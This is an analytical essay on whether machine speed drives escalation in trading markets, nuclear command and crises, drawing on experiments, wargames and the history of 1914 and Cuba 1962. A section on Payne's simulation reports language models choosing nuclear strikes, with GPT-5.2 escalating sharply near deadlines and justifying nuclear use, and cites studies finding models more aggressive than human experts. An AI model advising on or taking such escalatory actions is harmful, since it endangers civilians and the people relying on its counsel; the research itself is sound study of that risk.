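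These are good reasons to doubt that software will soon run whole campaigns. They apply less to narrow tasks, because Lindsay accepts that automation works where a problem is stable and well defined. He also names intelligence analysis as a promising use, which fits the American military's heavy use of Maven in the war with Iran. A border crisis between two well-prepared armies could include several such tasks, like locating enemy guns and firing back at them.

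Friction may also fail to prevent a race for speed. Lindsay himself expects each commercial success of AI to raise both hopes of faster war and fears about the balance of power. Governments that believe a rival can act faster will try to match its speed, even if neither side's system would work in combat.

### What happened when traders raced

Financial firms have competed on machine speed for longer than armies have, and exchanges record the results to the millisecond. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices should move together, so when one moves first, the fastest trader can buy or sell the other at its old price and make an almost certain profit.

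The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Because firms had spent heavily on faster connections, a trader had to be much faster to make the same profit. A trader whose equipment was good enough in 2005 would have made almost nothing with it six years later.

Budish, Cramton and Shim blamed exchange rules for the race among traders to be fastest. Exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader with a tiny lead can take the whole profit. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then fills them together at a single price. Arriving a millisecond before the others would usually gain a trader nothing, so traders would have to compete on price instead.

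Speed can also make a market fail suddenly. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped erase about $1 trillion from the value of American shares within minutes, before prices recovered. According to Altmann and Sauer, "circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, prevented further damage.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models how AI could make such failures more likely. Investors decide simultaneously whether to stay or to run, which means selling or withdrawing their money. A crisis follows if the share of investors who run exceeds the market's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Running neither costs nor earns anything. Staying costs c either way and earns b only if there is no crisis.

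An investor who is undecided between running and staying treats every share of other investors running, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis then equals the market's resilience, so staying is worthwhile only if resilience is above c / b. Below that tipping point, everyone has reason to run.

Danielsson and Uthemann then add a difference in speed. AI investors who run always get out in time, while human investors succeed with probability p. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, the tipping point becomes

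tipping point = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c / b is 0.5 and humans get out in time 60% of the time. If all investors are human, a crisis occurs when resilience is below 0.30. That threshold rises to 0.40 if half the investors use AI, and to 0.50 if all of them do. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would avoid a crisis if all its investors were human, but not if half used AI. The threshold rises because AI lets more of the investors who try to leave succeed, and each exit hurts those who stay, which gives everyone more reason to leave early.

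This resembles pre-emption in a military crisis, but investors in the model choose only once, simultaneously, and speed matters only because it makes escape more certain. The model can show that fast players make a system more fragile, but not how quickly players would speed up in response to each other.

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to calm markets on ordinary days by absorbing small shocks, but to make rare crises faster and more severe. If the same were true of automated systems at a border, years of handling small incidents well would be poor evidence that they could handle a large one.

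The comparison with finance is imperfect in several ways. An exchange can impose batch auctions or a halt on every trader, but Scharre notes that states have no regulator above them and would have to agree on such limits themselves. Even in finance, Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that fixed halts would contain AI that had learned to anticipate them.

Traders also race thousands of times a day, so they usually discover a faulty program early, while the losses are bearable. Armed states may go decades without a serious crisis, and a war would do irreversible damage. A state that falls behind also cannot quit the race as a trading firm can, because it cannot move away from its neighbour.

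The military race is less dangerous than the trading race in one respect. A state with a secure second-strike capability can still deter an attack even if its rivals always respond faster, whereas the second trader to reach an outdated price gets nothing.

### The requirement in doctrine

Nuclear planners felt pressure to act fast long before machine learning. Altmann and Sauer explain that when the superpowers put several warheads on each missile, both had more reason to fear a disarming first strike and felt more pressure to launch on warning.

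Pre-delegation reduces the same pressure by removing the need to contact the capital for authorization. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances.

American officials have spoken openly about this requirement in conventional war. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except against threats that move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete". This limit therefore depended partly on what a rival did.

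Chinese military writers call war shaped by AI "intelligentized" warfare. Scharre reports that some Chinese scholars foresee a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". These predictions do not show that either military has ordered its forces to fight that way, but an officer who reads that the other side expects such a war has a reason to prepare for one.

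In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin applied the argument to nuclear retaliation. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that a first strike might cripple the American command system before a president could order retaliation. They concluded that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

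Their worry is reasonable, because submarines that survive an attack are of little use if no one can send them an order. Automation is one answer, but a government could also protect its ability to retaliate without giving a machine the decision, by building communications that are harder to destroy or settling in advance who takes command if the president dies.

The proposal also goes further than most advocates of military AI want. At the *PONI Live Debate*, an event on AI in nuclear command held by CSIS, a Washington research institute, one speaker supported using AI across almost the entire system, but even he opposed automated authority to release nuclear weapons. Shanahan holds that only human leaders should make launch decisions. This wish for control does limit automation, but it protects only the final decision. Governments can still speed up everything that comes before it and leave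 the person in charge with very little time.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to building an automated nuclear response. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

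Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the officer still had to decide. In effect, it was pre-delegation in which a machine checked whether the conditions had been met. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call it a fundamentally defensive system because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. They think some form of it may still be active.

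In a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system gave Soviet leaders more time. A leader facing an uncertain warning might feel that he had to launch before the missiles landed. If he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could switch Perimeter on and wait. The system's secrecy gives this account some support, because a secret system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter the United States.

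The evidence for this is mainly testimony from people involved, and no one can test how a Soviet leader would have behaved. The logic is sound, but it depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter required an actual explosion, so a false satellite warning could not trigger it, and leaders could wait out a doubtful alarm. A system that fired on the warning itself would have the opposite effect, because it would leave no time to find a mistake and the other side would know that any faulty sensor could start a war.

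### Whether automated threats work better

A government might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. A nuclear-armed rival may doubt a leader's threat of nuclear war because carrying it out would probably destroy the leader's own country. Fear of destruction would not stop a computer from carrying out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz compare switching on an automated system to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

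Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile or aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat, and said whether they would support NATO doing so.

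| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 percentage points lower |

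In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the automated version that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the other two experiments because people might be able to override a real system. The change made the two kinds of threat harder to tell apart and the test more demanding.

The Members of Parliament thought an automated launch no more likely than one ordered by Putin, but they were less willing to risk the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can reason with it. They might also have found it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 117 participants.

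Automating the threat also affected the politicians less than making it explicit did. They first read a scenario in which Putin only hinted at a nuclear response. According to the earlier version of the study, making the threat explicit raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. A government that wants to frighten a rival can get most of this effect by making its threat explicit, while keeping control of its weapons.

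A real rival would also know less than the participants did. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside, because the difference may be a single software setting. A leader could claim to have given up control while secretly keeping it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a demonstration or a public commitment could make the claim more believable. They also expect many leaders to hesitate, because they would risk escalation and lose personal control.

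In the first experiment, the public rated the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated. The Members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat, because its rival may back down to avoid one. But a rival that believes its safety depends on a machine making no mistakes also has a reason to destroy the machine first. The participants could choose only whether to help defend Estonia, so the experiments did not measure how many would have preferred to destroy the machine.

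## What experiments and wargames show about deciding under time pressure

The speed loop predicts that people with less time will make more dangerous choices. To test this properly, researchers would give similar people the same decision and vary only the time they have. Few studies come close to this design. Others change the instructions or the scenario along with the time, some have no comparison group, and one recent simulation of a nuclear crisis used AI models instead of people.

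### Fifteen seconds to order an air strike

In June 2023, Rathbun and colleagues asked 1,253 American adults to imagine being president. A hostile state had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour that mattered to the United States, and it had ignored an American demand to withdraw them. The hostile state had no nuclear weapons, and its military was about half as powerful as the American forces in the region. Participants could keep looking for a diplomatic solution or order carrier aircraft to strike the hostile state's forces.

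One randomly chosen group read that a rapid response was necessary and tried to answer within 15 seconds while a timer ran down. The other group was told to weigh the pros and cons and could not answer for the first 30 seconds. The fast group took 7 seconds on average and the slow group took 43. In the fast group, 28% supported air strikes, compared with 21% in the slow group. With roughly 600 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 2 to 12 percentage points.

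The researchers also told half of the participants that they had already threatened the challenger with serious military consequences. This raised support for air strikes too, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from the effect of haste. The researchers found no sign that haste affected hawkish people more than others, or conservatives more than liberals.

The experiment varied two other things along with the time available. The advice to weigh the pros and cons might make people more cautious however long they have. The statement that a rapid response was necessary also described the crisis itself, so a participant could reasonably conclude that diplomacy would take too long. Because every group had a time rule, the result could mean either that haste made people more aggressive or that reflection made them less so. Rathbun and colleagues present the time limit as a way to bring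 out intuition, and they do not claim that real leaders always have to decide quickly.

Attacking was fairly safe in the scenario because the challenger was weak and had no nuclear weapons. American forces were in no danger of being destroyed if the president waited. The experiment therefore measures how readily people enforce a demand and has little to do with pre-emption.

A real president would also have advisers. Suppose five of them vote, and each independently favours air strikes with the probabilities found in the experiment. A majority would vote for strikes about 7% of the time after reflection and 14% of the time in haste. Strikes are less likely than when one person decides, but haste now doubles their likelihood. Real advisers influence each other, however, and Rathbun and colleagues cite research in which hawkish biases survived group discussion and may have grown.

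### Hawks and doves with ten seconds to choose

*Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Università Cattolica in Milan, adds the missing comparison group. In its experiment, 1,120 British adults each played one round of Hawk-Dove against an anonymous stranger for small amounts of real money. Each player started with 160 points and chose either to fight for a 120-point prize (Hawk) or to behave peacefully (Dove). Two Doves shared the prize, and a Hawk facing a Dove took all of it. Two Hawks fought, and the fight cost more than the prize was worth. Players saw the choices labelled only A and B.

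The researchers divided the players at random into four groups of 280.

| Time rule | Average time taken | Players who chose Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15 seconds | 31% |
| Decide within 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 40% |
| Wait at least 60 seconds | 81 seconds | 24% |
| Wait at least 60 seconds and write down a reason | 90 seconds | 22% |

The rise in Hawk choices under the 10-second limit is no longer statistically significant without the 50 players who overran the limit. The regression results imply that about two thirds of those players chose Hawk, compared with roughly 35% of the players who answered in time.

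Bilancini and colleagues argue that the players who ran over the time limit may have felt it most, since even they decided faster than the players with no time rule. But the late players also saw a new screen with a message to hurry and the extra seconds in a red box, and this warning may have flustered or annoyed them.

Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, explain that excluding participants who miss a time limit can make the groups differ in more than decision time, while including them usually dilutes the effect of time pressure. They cite two studies that avoided this problem by letting participants practise with the screen first.

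Together, the two delayed groups chose Hawk 23% of the time, significantly less often than the 31% with no time rule, and this fall in hostility does not depend on the late players. Bilancini and colleagues therefore have better evidence that an enforced wait calms people than that haste makes them aggressive. Part of the difference that Rathbun and colleagues found may also come from their 30-second wait calming people.

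The researchers also varied how destructive a fight between two Hawks was. In the mildest version, a player who met a Hawk with force ended with 152 points, slightly less than the 160 for yielding. In the harshest version, that player ended with nothing. Deterrence relies on people fighting less when fights become more destructive. The players who had to wait did fight less as fights became more destructive, but there was no visible change in how often the others fought.

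If governments behaved this way, a rival in a hurry might ignore the consequences meant to deter it. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Players with no time rule also responded little to the cost, so the cause may be that players were not made to stop and think, rather than that they were rushed.

### Greed and fear in the payoffs

Hawk-Dove differs from a crisis in which both sides fear a first strike. The table compares Hawk-Dove with the earlier example of a large first-mover advantage and shows the losses in that example as negative numbers.

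| Own choice | Hawk-Dove, other is peaceful | Hawk-Dove, other fights | First-strike crisis, rival waits | First-strike crisis, rival strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 220 | 160 | 0 | −100 |
| Attack | 280 | 0 to 152 | −40 | −70 |

In Hawk-Dove, a player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent and yielding to an aggressive one. These incentives are reversed in the first-strike crisis, where a government does best by leaving a peaceful rival alone and attacking one that is about to strike. Hawk-Dove therefore tests greed, which Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the predatory motive, but not the fear that drives pre-emption.

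After choosing, each player estimated what share of the others had chosen Hawk. Players with the 10-second limit gave estimates about 6 percentage points higher than those with no time rule, so haste may make people expect more hostility. In this game, that expectation was a reason to yield, yet the hurried players fought more often. In a first-strike crisis, it would be a reason to attack.

### When haste makes people cooperate

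Much of the earlier research on time limits found the opposite. Evans and Rand conclude that people cooperate more when made to decide quickly and intuitively, and act more selfishly when made to deliberate. Most of this evidence comes from games such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by being selfish.

They explain it with the social heuristics hypothesis, which Rand helped to develop. In daily life people meet again and have reputations to protect, so cooperation usually benefits them. They get into the habit of cooperating and follow it when they have no time to think. With more time, they notice that an anonymous stranger cannot return the favor or punish them, and they keep the money.

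The hypothesis predicts that haste affects choices only when the habit conflicts with the immediate payoff. A meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants fits this prediction. Relying on intuition raised cooperation in games where selfishness always paid more, but made no difference in games where cooperating could pay more. Bilancini and colleagues note that other researchers have published evidence against the hypothesis.

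The findings could be consistent if intuition repeats whatever has usually worked in similar situations. Rathbun and colleagues explain automatic retaliation similarly, but they attribute it to the experience of the species rather than of one person. Someone dividing money with a stranger may then default to cooperation, and someone whose demand an armed challenger has just refused may default to force. A hurried leader's choice would depend on which of these situations the crisis resembled.

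Habits can also change. Evans and Rand describe experiments in which people who repeatedly played games that rewarded cooperation were more generous toward strangers afterward. An officer's first impulse in a crisis may similarly depend on whether years of exercises rewarded holding fire. Experiments with members of the public can't show what that impulse would be.

This explanation fits Hawk-Dove less well, because the players had neutral labels and had received no threat. Willingness to take risks might explain that result better. Players who chose Dove were sure of at least 160 points, while those who chose Hawk could get anywhere from 0 to 280. Players who described themselves as willing to take risks chose Hawk more often. Bilancini and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which time pressure made people take more risks when they stood to gain.

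Risk-taking could also explain the results of another game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating brings the best result if the other hunter does the same and the worst if he doesn't. Evans and Rand report that time pressure made players more cooperative in this game and less sensitive to the payoffs. Cooperating is the risky choice in the Stag Hunt, while fighting is the risky choice in Hawk-Dove, so a hurried player who takes more risks will cooperate more in the first game and fight more in the second.

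The first-strike crisis in the table has the structure of a Stag Hunt. Both sides do best if neither attacks, but a side that holds back while the other attacks loses the most. Waiting is the riskier choice because a side that waits loses either nothing or 100, while a side that strikes loses 40 or 70. If time pressure simply makes people take more risks, it should make them more willing to wait.

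That would be good for crisis stability, but the evidence gives it little direct support. The studies of risk-taking that Bilancini and colleagues rely on concern gains, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis choose between losses. In a Stag Hunt, moreover, a player who misplaces trust loses only a little money. The Stag Hunt result still seriously challenges the assumption that haste always favours the first strike, because that game is the closest of the three to the problem Schelling analysed.

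People can also decide quickly without being rushed, since those who set their own pace answer fastest when they clearly prefer one option. Evans and Rand report that these quick choices tend to be either very generous or very selfish, but that forcing people to hurry doesn't make their choices more extreme. A government that answers within an hour may be short of time or may already know what it wants, and only the first case is evidence about time pressure.

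### People working with AI

None of these experiments gave participants an AI system. RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame set in East Asia in which players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve.

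The wargame shows one way machine speed could cause escalation, but it does not measure how likely that is. Wargames of this kind have no control group, so they can't show whether the same players would have avoided escalation with slower weapons. The designers also decide in advance what the machines can do and how they react.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the results of an exercise on AI advice in a crisis over Taiwan. The exercise suggested that such advice could slow decisions as well as speed them up. Leaders who receive a recommendation from an unfamiliar system may stop to ask how it reached its answer and whether they should trust it. Checking warning software also takes time, but here the delay comes from the leaders themselves. A discussion exercise can identify these effects but can't measure which would be larger.

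### Language models with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used language models instead of human players in a wargame. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

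Each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and then a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only descriptions of them. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward scored 175, using one on a military target 450, and threatening major cities 850.

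Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The median of GPT-5.2's highest actions was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. If nuclear use were unrelated to the kind of game, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

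The other two models hardly changed their average level of escalation. The wins in the table exclude the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

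GPT-5.2 twice reached the top of the scale, an all-out attack, without choosing it. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one to represent an accident or a misunderstood order. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and this rule turned both into all-out attacks. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a game.

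Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is usually restrained because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. This training may make the model reluctant to escalate, but still able to do so when it faces certain defeat. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. Whatever the cause, he warns that a military that tests a model only in open-ended scenarios might think it cautious and then receive very different advice as a deadline approaches.

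### A last chance is different from a lack of time

Payne counted his deadlines in turns, so a closer deadline gave the models fewer chances to recover but no less time to reason. They went through the same steps of written reasoning whether the deadline was ten turns away or one. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 justified using a nuclear weapon by writing that "there is no future turn to recover".

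The result therefore concerns what a government loses by waiting, not how well it judges in a hurry. A government can face either problem without the other. It may have months to consider a decision and still feel that its last chance is approaching, perhaps because its rival will soon have a better missile defence. Another government may have ten minutes to judge a radar warning but lose nothing by waiting, because its submarines would survive an attack.

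Payne also did not vary the deadline separately from the scenario, as he acknowledges in a footnote. The open-ended games concerned alliances and the rise of a new power, while those with deadlines concerned a race for minerals, a military standoff, a threat to overthrow the government and a feared nuclear attack. In the last of these, the prompt stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini's deliberate all-out attack came in this scenario. A model that escalates after reading such a prompt may be responding to the stakes, the deadline or the instruction.

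Payne thinks the deadline is the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. But Claude and Gemini already escalated so much in the open-ended games that their behavior is a poor guide to whether the other scenarios were more provocative. Payne also mentions early rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first. Those rounds would be a much better comparison, but the paper's list of open-ended games does not include the first-strike scenario.

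The same scenario also produced a cautious response when Claude played it against Gemini. Claude wrote in its reasoning that intelligence about the enemy's preparations was incomplete, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Although the scenario said that hesitation means destruction, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions, and it eventually won.

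### How the rules rewarded escalation

In each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won outright once it was five points ahead. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the result. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose an all-out attack in the same turn.

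The simulation's rules largely leave out second-strike capability, because a side could launch an all-out attack and win before its opponent could retaliate. A losing side near the deadline could win by suddenly escalating much further than its opponent. This helps explain why 6 of the 12 deadline games ended on the deadline or within two turns of it.

The rules also limit what the games can show about restraint. Payne found that opponents in the open-ended games came to expect GPT-5.2 to hold back and escalated because of it, much as a rival might if it read delay as weakness. But the rules took territory from the milder player regardless of what the opponent expected, and one of the open-ended prompts stated that inaction would look like strategic weakness. The simulation therefore built in the penalty for restraint that a researcher would want to test.

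Reading restraint as weakness could also be a mistake, because an opponent that has held back for most of a game may have different reasons on the last turn. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game.

Threats mostly failed to make opponents back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Leaders in past nuclear crises have made concessions, which is a good reason not to treat the models as substitutes for people.

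The paper also reports some results inconsistently. For example, the main text says that the use of nuclear weapons led opponents to de-escalate 18% of the time, while an appendix puts the figure at 14%. With only 21 games, such differences are small in absolute terms, but the study's exact percentages deserve little weight. Payne describes the games as too few for firm statistical conclusions about every finding, and he expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested and perhaps behave differently.

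Earlier simulations had raised concerns about language models as military advisers. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, models and national security experts faced the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested time pressure. But the effect of framing is another reason to doubt how much Payne's deadlines mattered, since he changed the framing and the deadline together.

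### Which links have experimental support

Whether moving first brings an advantage, the first link in the loop, depends mostly on weapons and geography, which these experiments cannot test. An experiment could test whether people who fear an attack strike first, and whether time pressure makes them do so more often. The closest evidence comes from the Stag Hunt, where time pressure increased cooperation. In Payne's simulation, the side with the role of aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but if each side were equally likely to win, the aggressor would still win at least 10 about 41% of the time. Both sides moved simultaneously, so the aggressor never struck first.

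Bargaining experiments support the second link, since sellers treated a slow refusal as a sign that the buyer was tempted. But according to Evans and Rand, observers draw conclusions from the speed of a decision only when they think the decision-maker was responsible for that speed, not when an outside cause such as a time limit explains it. A rival who knows that software or legal procedures set a government's pace should therefore learn less from how fast it answers.

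The third link, that fear of looking slow makes each side faster, has only indirect support. Buyers in the bargaining experiments decided faster when they knew sellers could see their timing, and RAND's players used autonomy to show resolve. But the buyers could speed up by thinking less, while a government might have to pay for faster equipment, give up a safety check or hand authority to a subordinate.

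The evidence for the fourth link is mixed. In two experiments, people with less time made more hostile choices, and in one of them they also expected more hostility from others. But the researchers set the time limit in both. No participant lost time because an opponent had become faster, so neither experiment tested a full cycle of the loop.

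## Have real crises followed this pattern?

In a real crisis, each side's time depends partly on what the other side does, so history can show the full feedback loop, which the experiments could not. But researchers cannot rerun July 1914 with slower trains to test whether speed changed the outcome. Four crises between 1914 and 2025 allow a rough test. For each, the questions are whether leaders believed that moving first would give them an advantage, whether they feared that delay would look weak, and whether one side's speed shortened the other's time.

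### July 1914

Most soldiers in the great armies of 1914 were reservists, who lived as civilians until their governments mobilised them. They then had to leave their jobs, collect rifles and board trains on schedules that staff officers had worked out years earlier. An army could multiply its strength this way in two weeks, so a country that started a few days late would face a much larger force at its border until it caught up.

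In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) collected what leaders said about those few days. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, told Austria on 30 July that every hour of delay made the situation worse. But the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed to think Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

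A head start also had to stay secret for a while, or the other side would start too. Van Evera found that Russian and French leaders feared secret German preparations. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped to mobilise without any public announcement, but red posters calling up the reservists then appeared in the streets. Rivals noticed signs of most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days. The largest lead anyone could gain was roughly two to four days, about the delay that leaders thought would matter.

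Russia's speed left Germany less time to decide. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July 1914. Reliable confirmation reached Berlin at 11:45 the next morning, and Germany ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. The German war plan left almost no time for diplomacy, because it required the army to seize Liège, a Belgian fortress city with a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare its defences.

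The advantage of attacking first was largely imaginary. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger, but European officers believed they had made attack stronger. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, calculated that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio is still two to one, and the defenders are firing from cover at men in the open. Van Evera argues that leaders who had understood this could have let the other side mobilise first without much fear. As with submarine tracking that does not work, a false belief about weapons was enough to make leaders think they had to act fast.

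Leaders also feared looking weak, but they worried more about making concessions than about replying slowly. Some Russian ministers thought their country's concessions in earlier Balkan disputes had only encouraged Germany and Austria. Austria took almost four weeks after the murder of its crown prince to send Serbia an ultimatum, even though its German ally urged it to hurry.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor went furthest in blaming the schedules, arguing in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway plans carried statesmen into a war none of them had intended. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the leaders understood the plans well. Sazonov and the Tsar hesitated over general mobilisation because they knew it would probably mean war, and they ordered it once they had concluded that war was coming anyway. In his view, the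 leaders chose the war, though the schedules help explain why it began that week. A review from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, discusses another of Trachtenberg's papers and adds that the approach of war itself pushed governments to look for a compromise. A government could therefore mobilise partly to bargain, knowing the risk.

The plans were also less rigid than the generals claimed. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that France would stay out of the war, and he asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke was sure that the plans could not change and told him it was impossible, so the Kaiser lost that option. But according to HistoryNet, German railway planners practised rerouting their trains every year, and Moltke never asked the officer in charge whether they could do it.

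Germany also felt a longer-term pressure to act. Its leaders expected Russia to become much stronger by about 1917, and many officers preferred to fight before then. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". A few more days in July would not have removed that motive. Van Evera concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure", which seems about right. All the links of the loop existed, but they affected governments that already had other reasons to fight.

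### Cuba, October 1962

Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962) also blamed inflexible timetables for the First World War. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls this interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy had read the book and did not want to repeat the mistakes it described.

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he expected to bomb at least the missile sites. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, because the Soviets might launch the ones that survived. The advantage of striking first would therefore be lost if Kennedy waited too long. The military chiefs also thought restraint would look weak. On 19 October Curtis LeMay,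 the head of the Air Force, compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and predicted that the Soviets would respond by pressuring Berlin.

Kennedy took six days to decide. In that time his advisers developed the idea of a naval blockade, and some of them objected that a surprise attack on a small country would resemble Pearl Harbor. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the air strike told Kennedy that even a very successful attack would destroy perhaps 90% of the known missiles. If Kennedy had ordered the strike on the first day, he might not have heard that estimate. No one in Washington knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

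Soviet leaders did not know about these six days of deliberation, but they could draw conclusions from what followed. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), a history by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali based partly on Soviet archives, describes their relief when Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, since they had feared an invasion. By 27 October the United States had still not attacked. Premier Nikita Khrushchev told his colleagues that he now thought an attack unlikely, and he added a demand that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey.

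This is probably the best historical evidence that a rival may read a pause as reluctance to fight and ask for more. But the same pause also made Khrushchev less afraid, and he had no reason to strike first at an opponent he did not expect to attack him. Kennedy eventually promised in secret to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. If his patience led him to concede more, the concession was small compared with the war that his patience may have prevented.

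Events moved faster than Kennedy or Khrushchev wanted. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, but he held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that time was running out, and this pressure helped to end the crisis. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles and had his answer read on Moscow radio, partly because diplomatic telegrams took hours.

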